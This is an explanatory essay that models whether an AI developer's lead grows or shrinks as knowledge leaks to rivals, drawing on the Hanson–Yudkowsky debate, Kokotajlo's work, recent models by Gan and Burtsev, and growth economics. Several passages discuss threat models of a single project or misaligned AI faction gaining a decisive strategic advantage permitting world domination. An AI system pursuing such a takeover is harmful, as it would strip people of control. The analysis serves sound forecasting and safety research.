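# Knowledge leakage between rivals and whether an AI lead grows

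## What is an AI lead, and what does it mean for knowledge to leak?

An AI lead is the advantage that the developer or group of AI systems with the most capable technology (the leader) has over a rival (the follower). Capable AI helps with AI research, so the leader can use its advantage to progress faster. Knowledge leaks when some of what the leader learns reaches the follower through published papers, departing staff, imitation or theft. The follower can then use it without repeating the work that produced it. If the feedback from AI into AI research is stronger than leakage, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can challenge the leader, whereas if leakage is stronger, rivals stay close together however fast the field moves.

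Knowledge also leaks between countries. Many accounts of economic growth hold that knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, which implies that the country that knows the most should pull further ahead every year. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why no country has done so. His answer was that knowledge does not stay inside national borders. He compared China, whose economy was then growing by about 8% a year, with Australia, at about 3%, and attributed China's faster growth to its ability to cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. One pair of countries is weak evidence, and China was also building factories and moving farm workers into them. Plenty of poor countries also had access to the same knowledge and did not catch up. But the comparison does show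 how a follower can grow faster than a leader without being better at research.

Yudkowsky used evolution as an example of a case with no leakage. The ancestors of humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because useful mutations in one line could not spread to the other. He speculated that better brains may have increased the benefit of further improvements to brains, which would be a biological version of knowledge producing knowledge. But he argued that this feedback would not have opened a wide gap if genes had kept passing between the two lines.

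### Would AI systems share their improvements?

Whether AI would resemble the countries or the primates was a central point of dispute between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The blog posts they exchanged in late 2008 make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

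Hanson expected improvements to spread among competitors. Early in his exchange with Yudkowsky, he listed factors that determine how far the best competitor outruns the rest, including two that concern leakage. Competitors copy the best effort more when they can learn more about each other's work, and they can use more of what they learn when they share more standards. He thought history supported this. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He accepted that the species barrier kept useful genes from reaching chimpanzees, but human innovations spread by imitation and communication, even if differences of language and culture slow them down. He therefore asked Yudkowsky why one AI's discoveries would not soon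 reach the others.

Yudkowsky replied that the internals of one AI are of little use to another. If two AI systems see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same source code. Sharing would be harder still between systems with different designs. As evidence, he pointed to the AI programs of 2008. A programmer could obtain raw data, such as a database of chess games, but nobody bought ready-made learned content to plug into a new system, because it was easier to let each program learn everything again. Yudkowsky thought the same barrier would apply to changes in a system's code, so an AI's improvements to itself, and the further gains that build on them, would mostly stay inside it. He allowed an exception for general insights, such as a new algorithm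 for a common task. But he thought an AI able to understand and apply those would already be able to do AI research, and he expected the explosive phase to have begun by then.

Hanson thought this was true only early in a technology's development. He argued that new technologies tend to arrive in many different styles and then converge, after which competitors work on small variations of a common approach and those who keep odd standards become marginal. Academic AI researchers neglected compatibility because they were rewarded for papers, he said, but commercial developers would care about it more. He also doubted that one team could get far alone, and gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose group demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and intended to use its tools to build better ones. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never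 pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson's explanation was that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had barely sped up Engelbart's own engineering, so the feedback was too weak for us to learn much about AI from the case.

By the end, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point", meaning the question of whether one project's progress could come mostly from within the project. He suspected the answer depended on how much of AI progress comes from a few deep insights into design, which one team might find and keep to itself, and how much comes from accumulated content, which many teams would share.

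So far, Hanson's forecast that AI systems would converge has been more accurate than Yudkowsky's that they would stay diverse. Most leading systems now use variants of one published design, the transformer. By 2013, Yudkowsky had partly moved towards Hanson's view. He noted that open-source chess programs had sped up progress by letting programmers share algorithms, and he no longer considered a widely shared takeoff unthinkable, though he still leaned towards a local one. A common design doesn't ensure that knowledge leaks, however. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, the leading projects also withheld most of their research, and a follower can't use a method it never hears about, even if its system is compatible.

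In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky also described conditions under which sharing would make little difference. Some technologies may improve so smoothly that no competitor gets far ahead, even if all of them keep secrets. Others may contain jumps so large that one more discovery lets its finder take over, regardless of what competitors had shared before. Sharing decides the outcome only between these extremes, where a competitor can pull ahead by compounding its discoveries if it keeps them private but not if it trades them. Yudkowsky placed advanced nanotechnology between the extremes and AI among the technologies with large jumps. Hanson answered that he had yet to see a good argument for treating AI so differently from every earlier technology.

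Yudkowsky later gave an extreme example, which he did not himself find plausible, of a simple trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. The runner-up will not happen to find the same trick in the same five seconds, and very little could leak in that time. Whether leakage is fast or slow therefore depends on how quickly the leader can use a discovery. In a less extreme version, the nearest competitor is seven days behind, and a late spurt in the leader's abilities turns those seven days into a large technological gap.

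### How to measure a lead

In that last example, the follower is seven days behind before the spurt and may still be seven days behind after it, so whether the lead has grown depends on how it is measured.

The capability gap is how far the follower's ability is below the leader's at a given moment, measured as a difference or a ratio. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current ability. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing. People often treat these measures as interchangeable, which does little harm when everyone advances at a constant speed.

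Ambiguity about what "lead" means does more harm when progress speeds up. Suppose research ability is scored so that 200 means twice the output of 100. The leader scores 100 at the start, 200 after 12 months, 400 after 18 months and 800 after 24 months. The follower scores 100 at month 12 and 400 at month 24. At month 12, the leader's methods are still reaching the follower, so the follower could double its score in a year even if the leader made no further progress. By month 24, the leader has stopped this leakage, and the follower would need 18 months to double its score through its own research.

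| Measure of the lead | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 100 points | 400 points |
| Ratio | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Calendar lag | 12 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | 18 months |

Over the same year, then, the lead has quadrupled, stayed the same, halved or grown by half. All four answers are correct, because each uses a different measure. The ratio measures how much more the leader can do today. The calendar lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's best technology if it retraces the leader's path at the leader's pace. The catch-up time is how long the advantage would last if the leader paused. Of the four measures, only catch-up time depends directly on how much will leak in the future.

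A follower that is only six months behind the leader in calendar time can still be very far behind in ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, distinguished between a lead counted in time and one counted in ideas in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a correction of his own earlier argument. He used historical analogy to make a rough guess at how long a lead would have to be to let its holder take over the world. A lead of about 30 years had plausibly been enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, so if AI brought something similar at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years would probably be enough. When a reader asked whether the capacity for a takeover should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo agreed that this might make a better model.

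A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to attempt domination, or might try and fail. Kokotajlo applied the term to any faction or entity, so the holder need not be a company or a state. An AI faction is one or more AI systems acting as a unit towards shared goals, in competition with other such units. It is misaligned if the systems' developers or users did not intend those goals. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported often hearing that it was very unrealistic to expect a single AI from a single project to gain a DSA alone. How realistic this is depends partly on how much rival projects learn from the leader.

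### What counts as leakage

Knowledge leaks when it passes from the leader to a follower in a form that lets the follower do more. The leaked item might be a training method, a piece of code, a list of failed experiments, or the file of numbers, called weights, that makes up a trained model. It counts as leakage whether the leader gave the knowledge away, sold it or lost it to a spy.

Independent rediscovery differs from leakage, although the two can look the same from outside. A follower that releases a similar system six months after the leader may have copied it or may have reached the same result from the same public starting point. Rediscovery is part of the follower's own research, meaning the progress it would make with no knowledge from the leader. The distinction matters for anyone hoping to preserve a lead through secrecy, because better security slows leakage but doesn't affect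 rediscovery.

Knowing how far ahead a rival is does not count as leakage either. A follower can read the leader's test scores every week without learning how to match them. The scores may persuade it to spend more, but then the extra progress comes from the spending. Learning that something can be done at all is a borderline case. Yudkowsky mentioned the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions. Knowing that a method works can save a rival from searching in the wrong places, and to that extent it is leakage.

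The leakage rate also depends on which two rivals are being compared. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI systems might trade improvements freely with one another while almost none of those improvements reached humans, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a biological brain. The AI systems would then stay close to one another in capability, while humans would fall far behind them, as chimpanzees fell behind humans.

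### Three ways to model it

The simplest way to put leakage into a model is to let the follower close a fixed share of the gap in each period. Write δ (delta) for that share. Each month, the follower's progress is then

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

If the gap is 100 points and δ is 5% a month, the follower gains 5 points from leakage in the first month. As the gap narrows, the monthly gain shrinks because there is less left to learn. One can also read δ as the chance that any given secret leaks in a given month. At 5%, a secret lasts 20 months on average, though some leak in the first week and a few last for years. This reading fits leakage through espionage or staff who change employers, where luck determines what leaks and when.

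Another approach assumes that a fixed share of discoveries becomes public at once and that the leader uses the rest while keeping them secret from rivals, as in Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas. Suppose the leader makes 50 discoveries a month and 90% of them are public. A follower that does no research of its own receives 45 and misses 5 each month. Since old secrets never come out, it is missing 120 after two years. If capability rises in step with the number of discoveries, the follower's calendar lag grows by about 1.2 months every year, without limit. A laboratory that publishes most of its papers but keeps its best ones secret would roughly fit this model.

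In the last approach, rivals learn each of the leader's discoveries after the same fixed delay, say 12 months, perhaps because by then they have taken apart the product that contains it. The follower therefore always knows everything the leader knew 12 months earlier, and can do at least what the leader could do then. Its calendar lag cannot exceed 12 months, even if it does no research itself and however fast the leader moves.

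The ceiling limits the follower's lag in time, but the gap in capability can still grow. If the leader's capability doubles every year, a follower at the maximum lag of 12 months is behind by a factor of 2. If the leader speeds up until its capability doubles every three months, the same 12 months contain four doublings, and the follower is behind by a factor of 16. The argument also assumes that the follower lacks only knowledge and can apply what it learns immediately. Economists call the ability to understand and use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. A follower that needs another five months to understand a leaked method can trail by as much as 17 months, and one without enough computer chips to run the method may fall even further behind.

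## How does the leakage rate decide whether a lead grows?

One of the simplest models of a growing lead comes from an argument that Kokotajlo made in 2019 and later withdrew. He started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A common reason to doubt that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in such a world was that it would have to produce more innovations than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo accepted the prediction but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a DSA.

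In Kokotajlo's model, many projects discover ideas, and each decides which to publish and which to hoard. A project can use all public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose that 90 ideas become public every month, while the leader finds and hoards another 10 and the runner-up another 8. The leader produces only a small part of the world's discoveries, but it gains 100 usable ideas a month while the runner-up gains 98, so its lead grows by 2 ideas every month. More public research would not help the runner-up close the gap, since the leader can use it too. Kokotajlo added that a project with more ideas should also find new ones faster, which would widen the gap more quickly.

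He imagined that the leading AI companies would eventually stop publishing, with the front-runner about a year ahead. Spies, sales and leaks might cut its lead to six months. He estimated that six months would by then bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers of 10 to 100 give only 5 to 50 years, though the upper end would still exceed the 30 years he thought sufficient for a DSA. The scenario also relied on his assumption that leaks between human organisations would not speed up nearly as much as research.

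### Counting the lead in ideas or in months

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in early 2021, Kokotajlo identified his mistake. He had shown that the lead would grow when measured in ideas, but had then treated it as a lead in time.

Suppose every project keeps everything it finds secret. The leader has more ideas, so it finds new ones faster, and its lead in ideas grows. But a follower with the same research ability will speed up in the same way once it has as many ideas as the leader has now. Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the highway three seconds after the first.

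He then supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. In the analogy, most of the leading car's acceleration now comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply because the second car no longer has to build up its speed alone.

Faster research can shrink the runner-up's lag in time even as the gap in ideas grows. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the runner-up is 300 ideas behind, or about three months of progress at 98 ideas a month. Research then becomes ten times faster everywhere, so the leader gains 1,000 ideas a month and the runner-up 980. A year later the runner-up is 540 ideas behind, but it needs only 17 days to gain that many. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need to be hoarding nearly 3,000 more ideas than the runner-up. If the pace of discovery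 is constant, hoarding a small share of ideas makes the lag grow slowly, as it did for the follower in the earlier example that missed 5 discoveries in every 50.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. In a reply to a reader, he said the correction led to "something close to the opposite conclusion" from his original one, at least where many projects share in the progress. He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single corporation to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he offered no calculation for the figure.

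### Leakage against acceleration

In both of Kokotajlo's cases, a hoarded idea stays secret until somebody else rediscovers it. If old secrets also leak, the follower can shorten its lag even if every new idea starts out secret.

As an illustration, take two rivals that are equally good at research, so that either would progress at the same speed if it had the same capability. Write f for the relation between capability and speed. The follower also learns from the leader at the leakage rate δ:

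leader's progress = f(leader's capability)

follower's progress = f(follower's capability) + δ × capability gap

Without leakage, the follower would pass through each level of capability as fast as the leader did, and its calendar lag would never change. Suppose that the lag is 6 months and the leakage rate δ is 5% a month. If the leader's speed has not changed much over those 6 months, the capability gap is about 6 months' worth of progress. In the first month, leakage passes on 5% of that gap, or 0.3 months' worth, and the lag falls to 5.7 months. The next month it falls by 5% of 5.7 months, and it keeps decaying at the rate δ.

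The capability gap can still grow while this happens. Measure the gap as a percentage of the leader's capability, and call the leader's percentage growth per month its pace. A leader that improves by 2% a month and is 6 months ahead has a proportional gap of about 12%. For short lags,

proportional gap ≈ pace × calendar lag.

Leakage cuts the lag by a fraction δ every month, so the proportional gap grows only while the leader's rate of improvement rises each month by a fraction larger than δ. If δ is 5%, a leader that improves by 2% this month would have to improve by more than 2.1% next month for the gap to grow.

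Suppose that leakage halves the lag every year, which corresponds to a δ of about 5.8% a month. After one year, the result depends on how quickly the pace has risen:

| | At the start | After a year, if the pace doubles every 6 months | After a year, if the pace doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Pace | 2% a month | 8% a month | 2.8% a month |
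| Proportional gap | 12% | 24% | 8.5% |

The leakage rate is the same in both cases, but the proportional gap doubles with the faster acceleration and falls to about 0.7 of its original size with the slower one. Between equal rivals, the lead therefore grows if the pace doubles in less time than leakage takes to halve the lag.

This rule of thumb treats the pace as roughly constant within the lag, which is a poor approximation when the pace doubles every few months. The gap is then larger than the lag multiplied by the follower's current speed, so leakage shortens the lag somewhat faster than δ suggests.

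Under steady exponential growth, the pace doesn't rise, and any positive leakage eventually closes the proportional gap. A chart of raw scores could still make the lead appear to grow. If each rival's own research yields 10% growth a month and δ is 5%, the difference in points widens by 5% a month even as the ratio of their capabilities approaches 1.

Some kinds of acceleration don't help the leader either. Suppose both rivals double their supply of computer chips every year. Both then speed up on the same date, and the follower passes through each level of capability faster than the leader did, so its lag shrinks even without leakage. The faster pace and the shorter lag cancel out, leaving the proportional gap unchanged. The extra chips act like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy. For a lead between equals to grow, the acceleration has to come from each rival's own capability.

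### How strong is the feedback?

Economists measure the strength of this feedback with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how much faster AI developers find improvements when their technology is 1% better and outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stay fixed. If developers find improvements more than 1% faster, the growth rate rises even without more outside inputs. If the increase is exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it is smaller, growth slows unless developers keep adding staff or chips.

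This gives the two-rival illustration a more precise condition. If the elasticity is constant, feedback raises the pace each month by a fraction equal to (elasticity − 1) × pace. The proportional gap therefore grows when

(elasticity − 1) × pace > δ.

With an elasticity of 1.5, a leader that improves by 4% a month sees its pace rise by 2% a month. If the leakage rate is 5% a month, leakage is faster than that rise and the rivals converge. When the leader improves by 20% a month, its pace rises by 10% a month and the rivals diverge. The threshold is an improvement of 10% a month, where the pace rises as fast as knowledge leaks. A constant leakage rate could therefore be high enough to make rivals converge for years, then become too low later in the same takeoff. But leakage would have shortened the lag during those years, and the acceleration can only magnify the lag that remains.

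The condition also suggests that feedback should not yet be widening leads between equal rivals. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They calculated that AI research would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index made that research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers implied about 9% since coding agents appeared, although the figure had been rising. If the estimate is right, the elasticity is below 1, and the proportional gap between two equal rivals would shrink even with no leakage. They described the uncertainty in both their data and their model as vast, so this is weak evidence about where the threshold lies. They also noted that elasticities can change, so a period of acceleration need not last.

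In the cases so far, knowledge flows only from leader to follower. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers that all learn from one another. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to measure how much further improvement each improvement generates, after allowing for research getting harder. Gains build on themselves if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

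In a simplified case of his equations, two identical labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research and receive another 0.4 from the other lab's improvements. An improvement that both labs have reproduces at 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so together they accelerate, although neither could alone. An advantage that only one lab has reproduces at 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and soon fades, because much of what it generates goes to the rival. Leakage in both directions can therefore speed up the whole field while closing the gap. This complicates the comparison between δ and acceleration, since some of the leader's acceleration may depend on what it learns from its rivals.

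Burtsev simulated a closed field and an open one. In the closed scenario, a leading lab with strong internal feedback exchanged little with two other labs, and their capabilities gradually diverged. In the open scenario, no lab could have accelerated alone, but with strong sharing the field went from human-level general AI to superintelligence in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the closed scenario. The open scenario was faster even though its baseline research effort was 20% lower. Burtsev chose all of these parameters for illustration. The scenarios also differed in how long an improvement took to feed back into research, so the figures don't isolate the effect of sharing.

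In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from the same frontier, and none can get ahead, however strong the feedback is. In practice, releases come after a delay and labs keep some research private, so this case does not fully apply.

### Catching up with a leader that stops

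The comparison between δ and acceleration assumes that the follower is as good at research as the leader. Often the follower is worse, and leakage has to replace research that it can't do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a follower to work out how long a leading country could pause AI development before a rival caught up. This follower, too, advances through its own research plus δ times the capability gap, and leakage stops if it overtakes the leader. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps used a closely related equation in the 1960s to model the spread of technology. The follower's own research speeds up as it gains computing power and capability, but Gan first solved a simpler version in which that research advances at a constant speed, a.

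When the leader halts, own research closes the same number of points every month, while leakage closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. Suppose that the gap is 60 points, δ is 10% a month and own research yields 2 points a month. The follower gains 8 points a month at first, 6 of them from leakage. At that speed it would catch up in 7.5 months. But after six months the gap is down to 24 points, and leakage contributes only 2.4 points a month. The follower needs 13.9 months in all. Gan showed that the catch-up time is

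ln(1 + u) / δ,

where ln is the natural logarithm and u is the ratio of leakage to own research at the moment when the leader halts. In this example u is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

Gan calls the 7.5 months in the example the raw lead. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, the raw lead equals the follower's calendar lag. When there is any leakage, the catch-up time is longer than the raw lead by a factor that depends only on u. This factor is close to 1 with almost no leakage and about 1.85 when u is 3, and it increases without limit as the follower depends more on leakage. So a follower that stays close behind an advancing leader mainly by copying it will need much longer than its calendar lag to catch up once the leader stops.

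Leakage alone never lets the follower overtake the leader. The follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks and nothing to copy at equal capability, so it can only pull ahead through its own research. In the example, if neither did any research of its own, the gap would halve about every seven months, from 60 points to 30 to 15, and never reach zero.

### A leader that keeps moving

Gan also worked out what happens when the leader advances at a constant speed, ν (nu). The leader adds ν points to the gap each month, while the follower's own research removes a points and leakage removes δ times the gap. These forces balance at a resting gap of

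(ν − a) / δ.

The gap moves towards this level whether it starts wider or narrower, because a wider gap leaks more. If the leader in the example moves at 8 points a month, the resting gap is (8 − 2) / 0.1 = 60 points. Halving the leakage rate would double it to 120. At constant speeds, the leakage rate determines where the gap settles, and any positive rate prevents it from growing forever. If the leader accelerates, the resting gap keeps growing, and the actual gap grows towards it.

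Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed gives the follower's lag in time, which is 7.5 months in the example. If the follower did no research of its own, the lag would settle at 1/δ, or 10 months, which is also how long a secret lasts on average at this leakage rate. A follower that can use what leaks will settle no more than 10 months behind a leader moving at any constant speed.

A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. At 5 points a month, the follower never passes it, but the resting gap falls to 30 points and the catch-up time falls towards 9.2 months. At 1 point a month, the leader is slower than the follower's own research, and the follower overtakes it after about 19.5 months.

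If the follower is weak, the leader can avoid falling behind even at a very low research speed. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same date and capability. Research speed there rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7% of its usual research computing. At full speed, the leader spends half of its total computing on capability research. It could cut this share to about 0.86% without ever falling behind, although the follower would come so close that the leader would have almost no time to respond to a surprise. If the leader cut the share to 0.5% and spent 25% on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

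### Where a leakage rate of 10.6% comes from

Gan's main scenario assumes a leakage rate of 10.6% of the gap per month. Nobody measured this rate. Gan chose it, together with the speed of the follower's own research, to make the model reproduce a 6-month calendar lag and a 12-month catch-up time. With these values, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from leakage.

Both targets came from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that the United States was about 4 to 8 months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It explained the difference by saying that much of China's progress came from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The group presented both figures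 as estimates and showed no calculation.

The result is sensitive to the targets. In the constant-speed version of his model, Gan kept the catch-up time at 12 months and varied the raw lead across the AI Futures Project's range. The table shows the share of progress that he found must come from leakage, and the leakage rates his formula then implies.

| Raw lead | Share of the follower's progress from leakage | Implied leakage rate |
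|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 24% a month |
| 6 months | 80% | 13% a month |
| 8 months | 58% | 7% a month |

A four-month uncertainty in the lead thus changes the leakage rate more than threefold. (The 6-month row differs from the main scenario because the main scenario allows research to accelerate.) Doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months matters much less, giving a leakage rate of 11.2%. Researchers can estimate the lag between AI developers from when their models reach the same scores. The catch-up time is harder to check because no leading country has halted for anywhere near a year. Gan described the targets as uncertain and the leakage parameters as products of the model, not causal estimates.

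Two followers with the same lag can also need very different times to catch up. Gan kept the 6-month lag and the follower's initial speed, but replaced some of the leakage with own research:

| Share of initial progress from leakage | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time if the leader halts | Catch-up time after both have paused for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
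| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |

Less leakage goes with faster catching up because a follower with little leakage must be good at research to be only 6 months behind, and its own research, unlike leakage, does not fade as the gap closes. The last column shows that a pause also weakens a lead. Both countries stop advancing, so the capability gap stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed research after two years would therefore move much faster than it could have at the start of the pause.

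Cutting leakage to a given follower helps the leader, but less than one might expect. In the main scenario, halving the leakage rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which the cut does not affect.

If neither country pauses in the same scenario, the lead grows in capability but shrinks in time. Gan measured capability on an index that runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. Gan reported that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9. He did not report the gap along the way, but solving his equations with his parameters shows that the calendar lag falls from 6 months to about 5, while the capability gap grows from 0.06 of the index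 to about 0.65.

Between equal rivals, a leakage rate of 10.6% would halve the lag every six and a half months. Here it barely shortens the lag, because most of the leakage just makes up for the follower's weak research. The leader's speed on the index rises about 28-fold. The leader covers the first half of the index in 15 months and the second half in 3, so a follower 5 months behind at the end has reached just over a third of the leader's level. The index has no natural unit, and a different scale would change the gap in level but not the 5-month lag.

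## What does the economics of growth say about spillovers and lasting leads?

Since the 1960s, economists have modelled why some countries catch up with the technological leader while others fall further behind. The outcome depends heavily on spillovers, meaning any benefit that a rival gets from the leader's research without paying its full cost. The calculations so far assumed that a follower learns more the further behind it is, and that rivals do not change how hard they work when knowledge leaks. Other models drop one or the other of these assumptions, and in them a lead can develop quite differently.

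### A lead that settles

Better-educated American farmers used to adopt new techniques earlier than others. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that education helped these farmers understand information from farm journals and seed companies and distinguish promising ideas from unpromising ones. A less educated farmer was wise to wait until his friends had used a technique successfully.

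Nelson and Phelps first modelled this as a fixed delay, which education shortens. They were not satisfied with it, because the delay stays the same however profitable the unused techniques are. In their second model, leakage closes a fixed share δ of the follower's distance from the best known technology every year, and education raises δ. Their follower does no research of its own, but Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, wrote the model in a form that includes it:

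follower's growth rate = g_F + δ × (leader's capability ÷ follower's capability − 1)

Here g_F is the growth rate that the follower's own research would produce, and g_L is the same for the leader. If the leader is better at research, it pulls ahead at first. But the further ahead it gets, the more leakage adds to the follower's growth, until both grow equally fast. The leader's capability then stays at a fixed multiple of the follower's:

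1 + (g_L − g_F) / δ

Suppose that their own research raises the leader's capability by 30% a year and the follower's by 10%, a difference of 20 percentage points, and that δ is 0.1 a year. When the leader is twice as capable as the follower, leakage adds 10 points to the follower's growth, half of what it needs to keep up. When the leader is three times as capable, leakage adds the full 20 points and the lead stops growing. If δ is 0.4, the lead settles at 1.5 times the follower's capability.

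This is the percentage-growth equivalent of the resting gap that Gan calculated for rivals moving at constant speeds. In both examples, the follower ends up growing by 30% a year, and two thirds of that growth comes from leakage. The leakage rate only determines how far behind the follower has to be to get that much growth from leakage, so a large, stable lead doesn't show that little is leaking.

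If leakage is very slow, with a δ of 0.01, the lead settles at 21 times. It would also head towards 21 times if δ stayed at 0.1 but the leader grew faster, raising the difference in growth from 0.2 to 2 a year.

### Followers too far behind to learn

In Nelson and Phelps's model, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's capability gets 11 times as much extra growth from leakage as one with a tenth. That is hard to believe of a country with few engineers or a company that has never trained a large model. Benhabib and Spiegel compared it with a logistic model, in which being far behind makes learning harder:

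follower's growth rate = g_F + δ × (1 − follower's capability ÷ leader's capability)

However far behind the follower is, leakage can now add no more than δ to its growth rate. If the leader's advantage in own research, g_L − g_F, is larger than δ, the follower can't keep up and the ratio grows without limit. If δ is larger, the lead settles at δ / (δ − (g_L − g_F)). With the same growth difference of 0.2 a year, the two models give these leads:

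| Leakage rate δ (per year) | Nelson–Phelps model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 times | grows without limit |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 0.4 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1.0 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The models barely differ when leakage is fast, because the follower never falls far behind. When leakage is slow, one model predicts a bounded lead and the other an unbounded one. Near the threshold, small changes in δ also have a large effect on the lead in the logistic model. Reducing δ from 0.25 to 0.21 raises the lead from 5 times to 21 times, compared with a rise from 1.8 to about 1.95 times in the Nelson–Phelps model. Predicting a lead therefore requires knowing both the leakage rate and whether followers learn more or less as they fall behind. Researchers can't easily find out how followers' learning changes with the gap while the rivals are close together.

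Acceleration is also more dangerous for the follower in the logistic model. If the leader's growth advantage keeps rising, it will eventually exceed any fixed δ, and the leader will then pull away even without improving its security.

One reason distant followers might learn less is that the most advanced techniques may not suit a country with much less capital per worker, as Susanto Basu and David Weil argued in work that Benhabib and Spiegel cited. Similarly, a training method that needs 100,000 chips is of little use to a developer with 1,000.

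Another reason is the cost of copying. In Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin's 1997 model, the leading country finds it cheaper to innovate and the follower finds it cheaper to imitate. Imitation becomes more expensive as the follower approaches the leader, because fewer easy ideas are left to copy. A follower far behind the leader can imitate for almost nothing, so it never drops out of reach and its growth rate ends up equal to the leader's. Benhabib and Spiegel showed that this result depends on imitation becoming almost free. When they gave imitation a minimum cost instead, they recovered the logistic model, in which a follower falls behind for good if, even at that minimum cost, it can't afford to copy ideas as fast as the leader produces them.

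### Why a copier needs its own research

Nelson and Phelps treated absorptive capacity, though not under that name, as a product of education. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 and 1990 that companies also build it by doing research. A company's researchers make discoveries, but they also learn enough to recognise and use what others discover.

If they are right, a follower can't stop doing research and just copy. Take the follower above with a δ of 0.4, which trails by a factor of 1.5 in the Nelson–Phelps model and 2 in the logistic one. Suppose it halves its research, which cuts its own growth from 10% to 5% a year, and that δ also halves, to 0.2. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the lead rises to a factor of 2.25. In the logistic model, the growth difference of 0.25 is now larger than δ, so the lead grows without limit.

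### Do countries behave this way?

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two models on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured capability by total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They used years of schooling as a proxy for the ability to do research and to absorb it. They fitted an equation with a shape parameter that equals −1 in the Nelson–Phelps model and 1 in the logistic model. Their main estimates of this parameter were 2.3 and 3.2. Neither differed reliably from 1, but both were above zero at the 10% significance level, which favours the logistic model.

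By these estimates, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because the United States had become better educated, but schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

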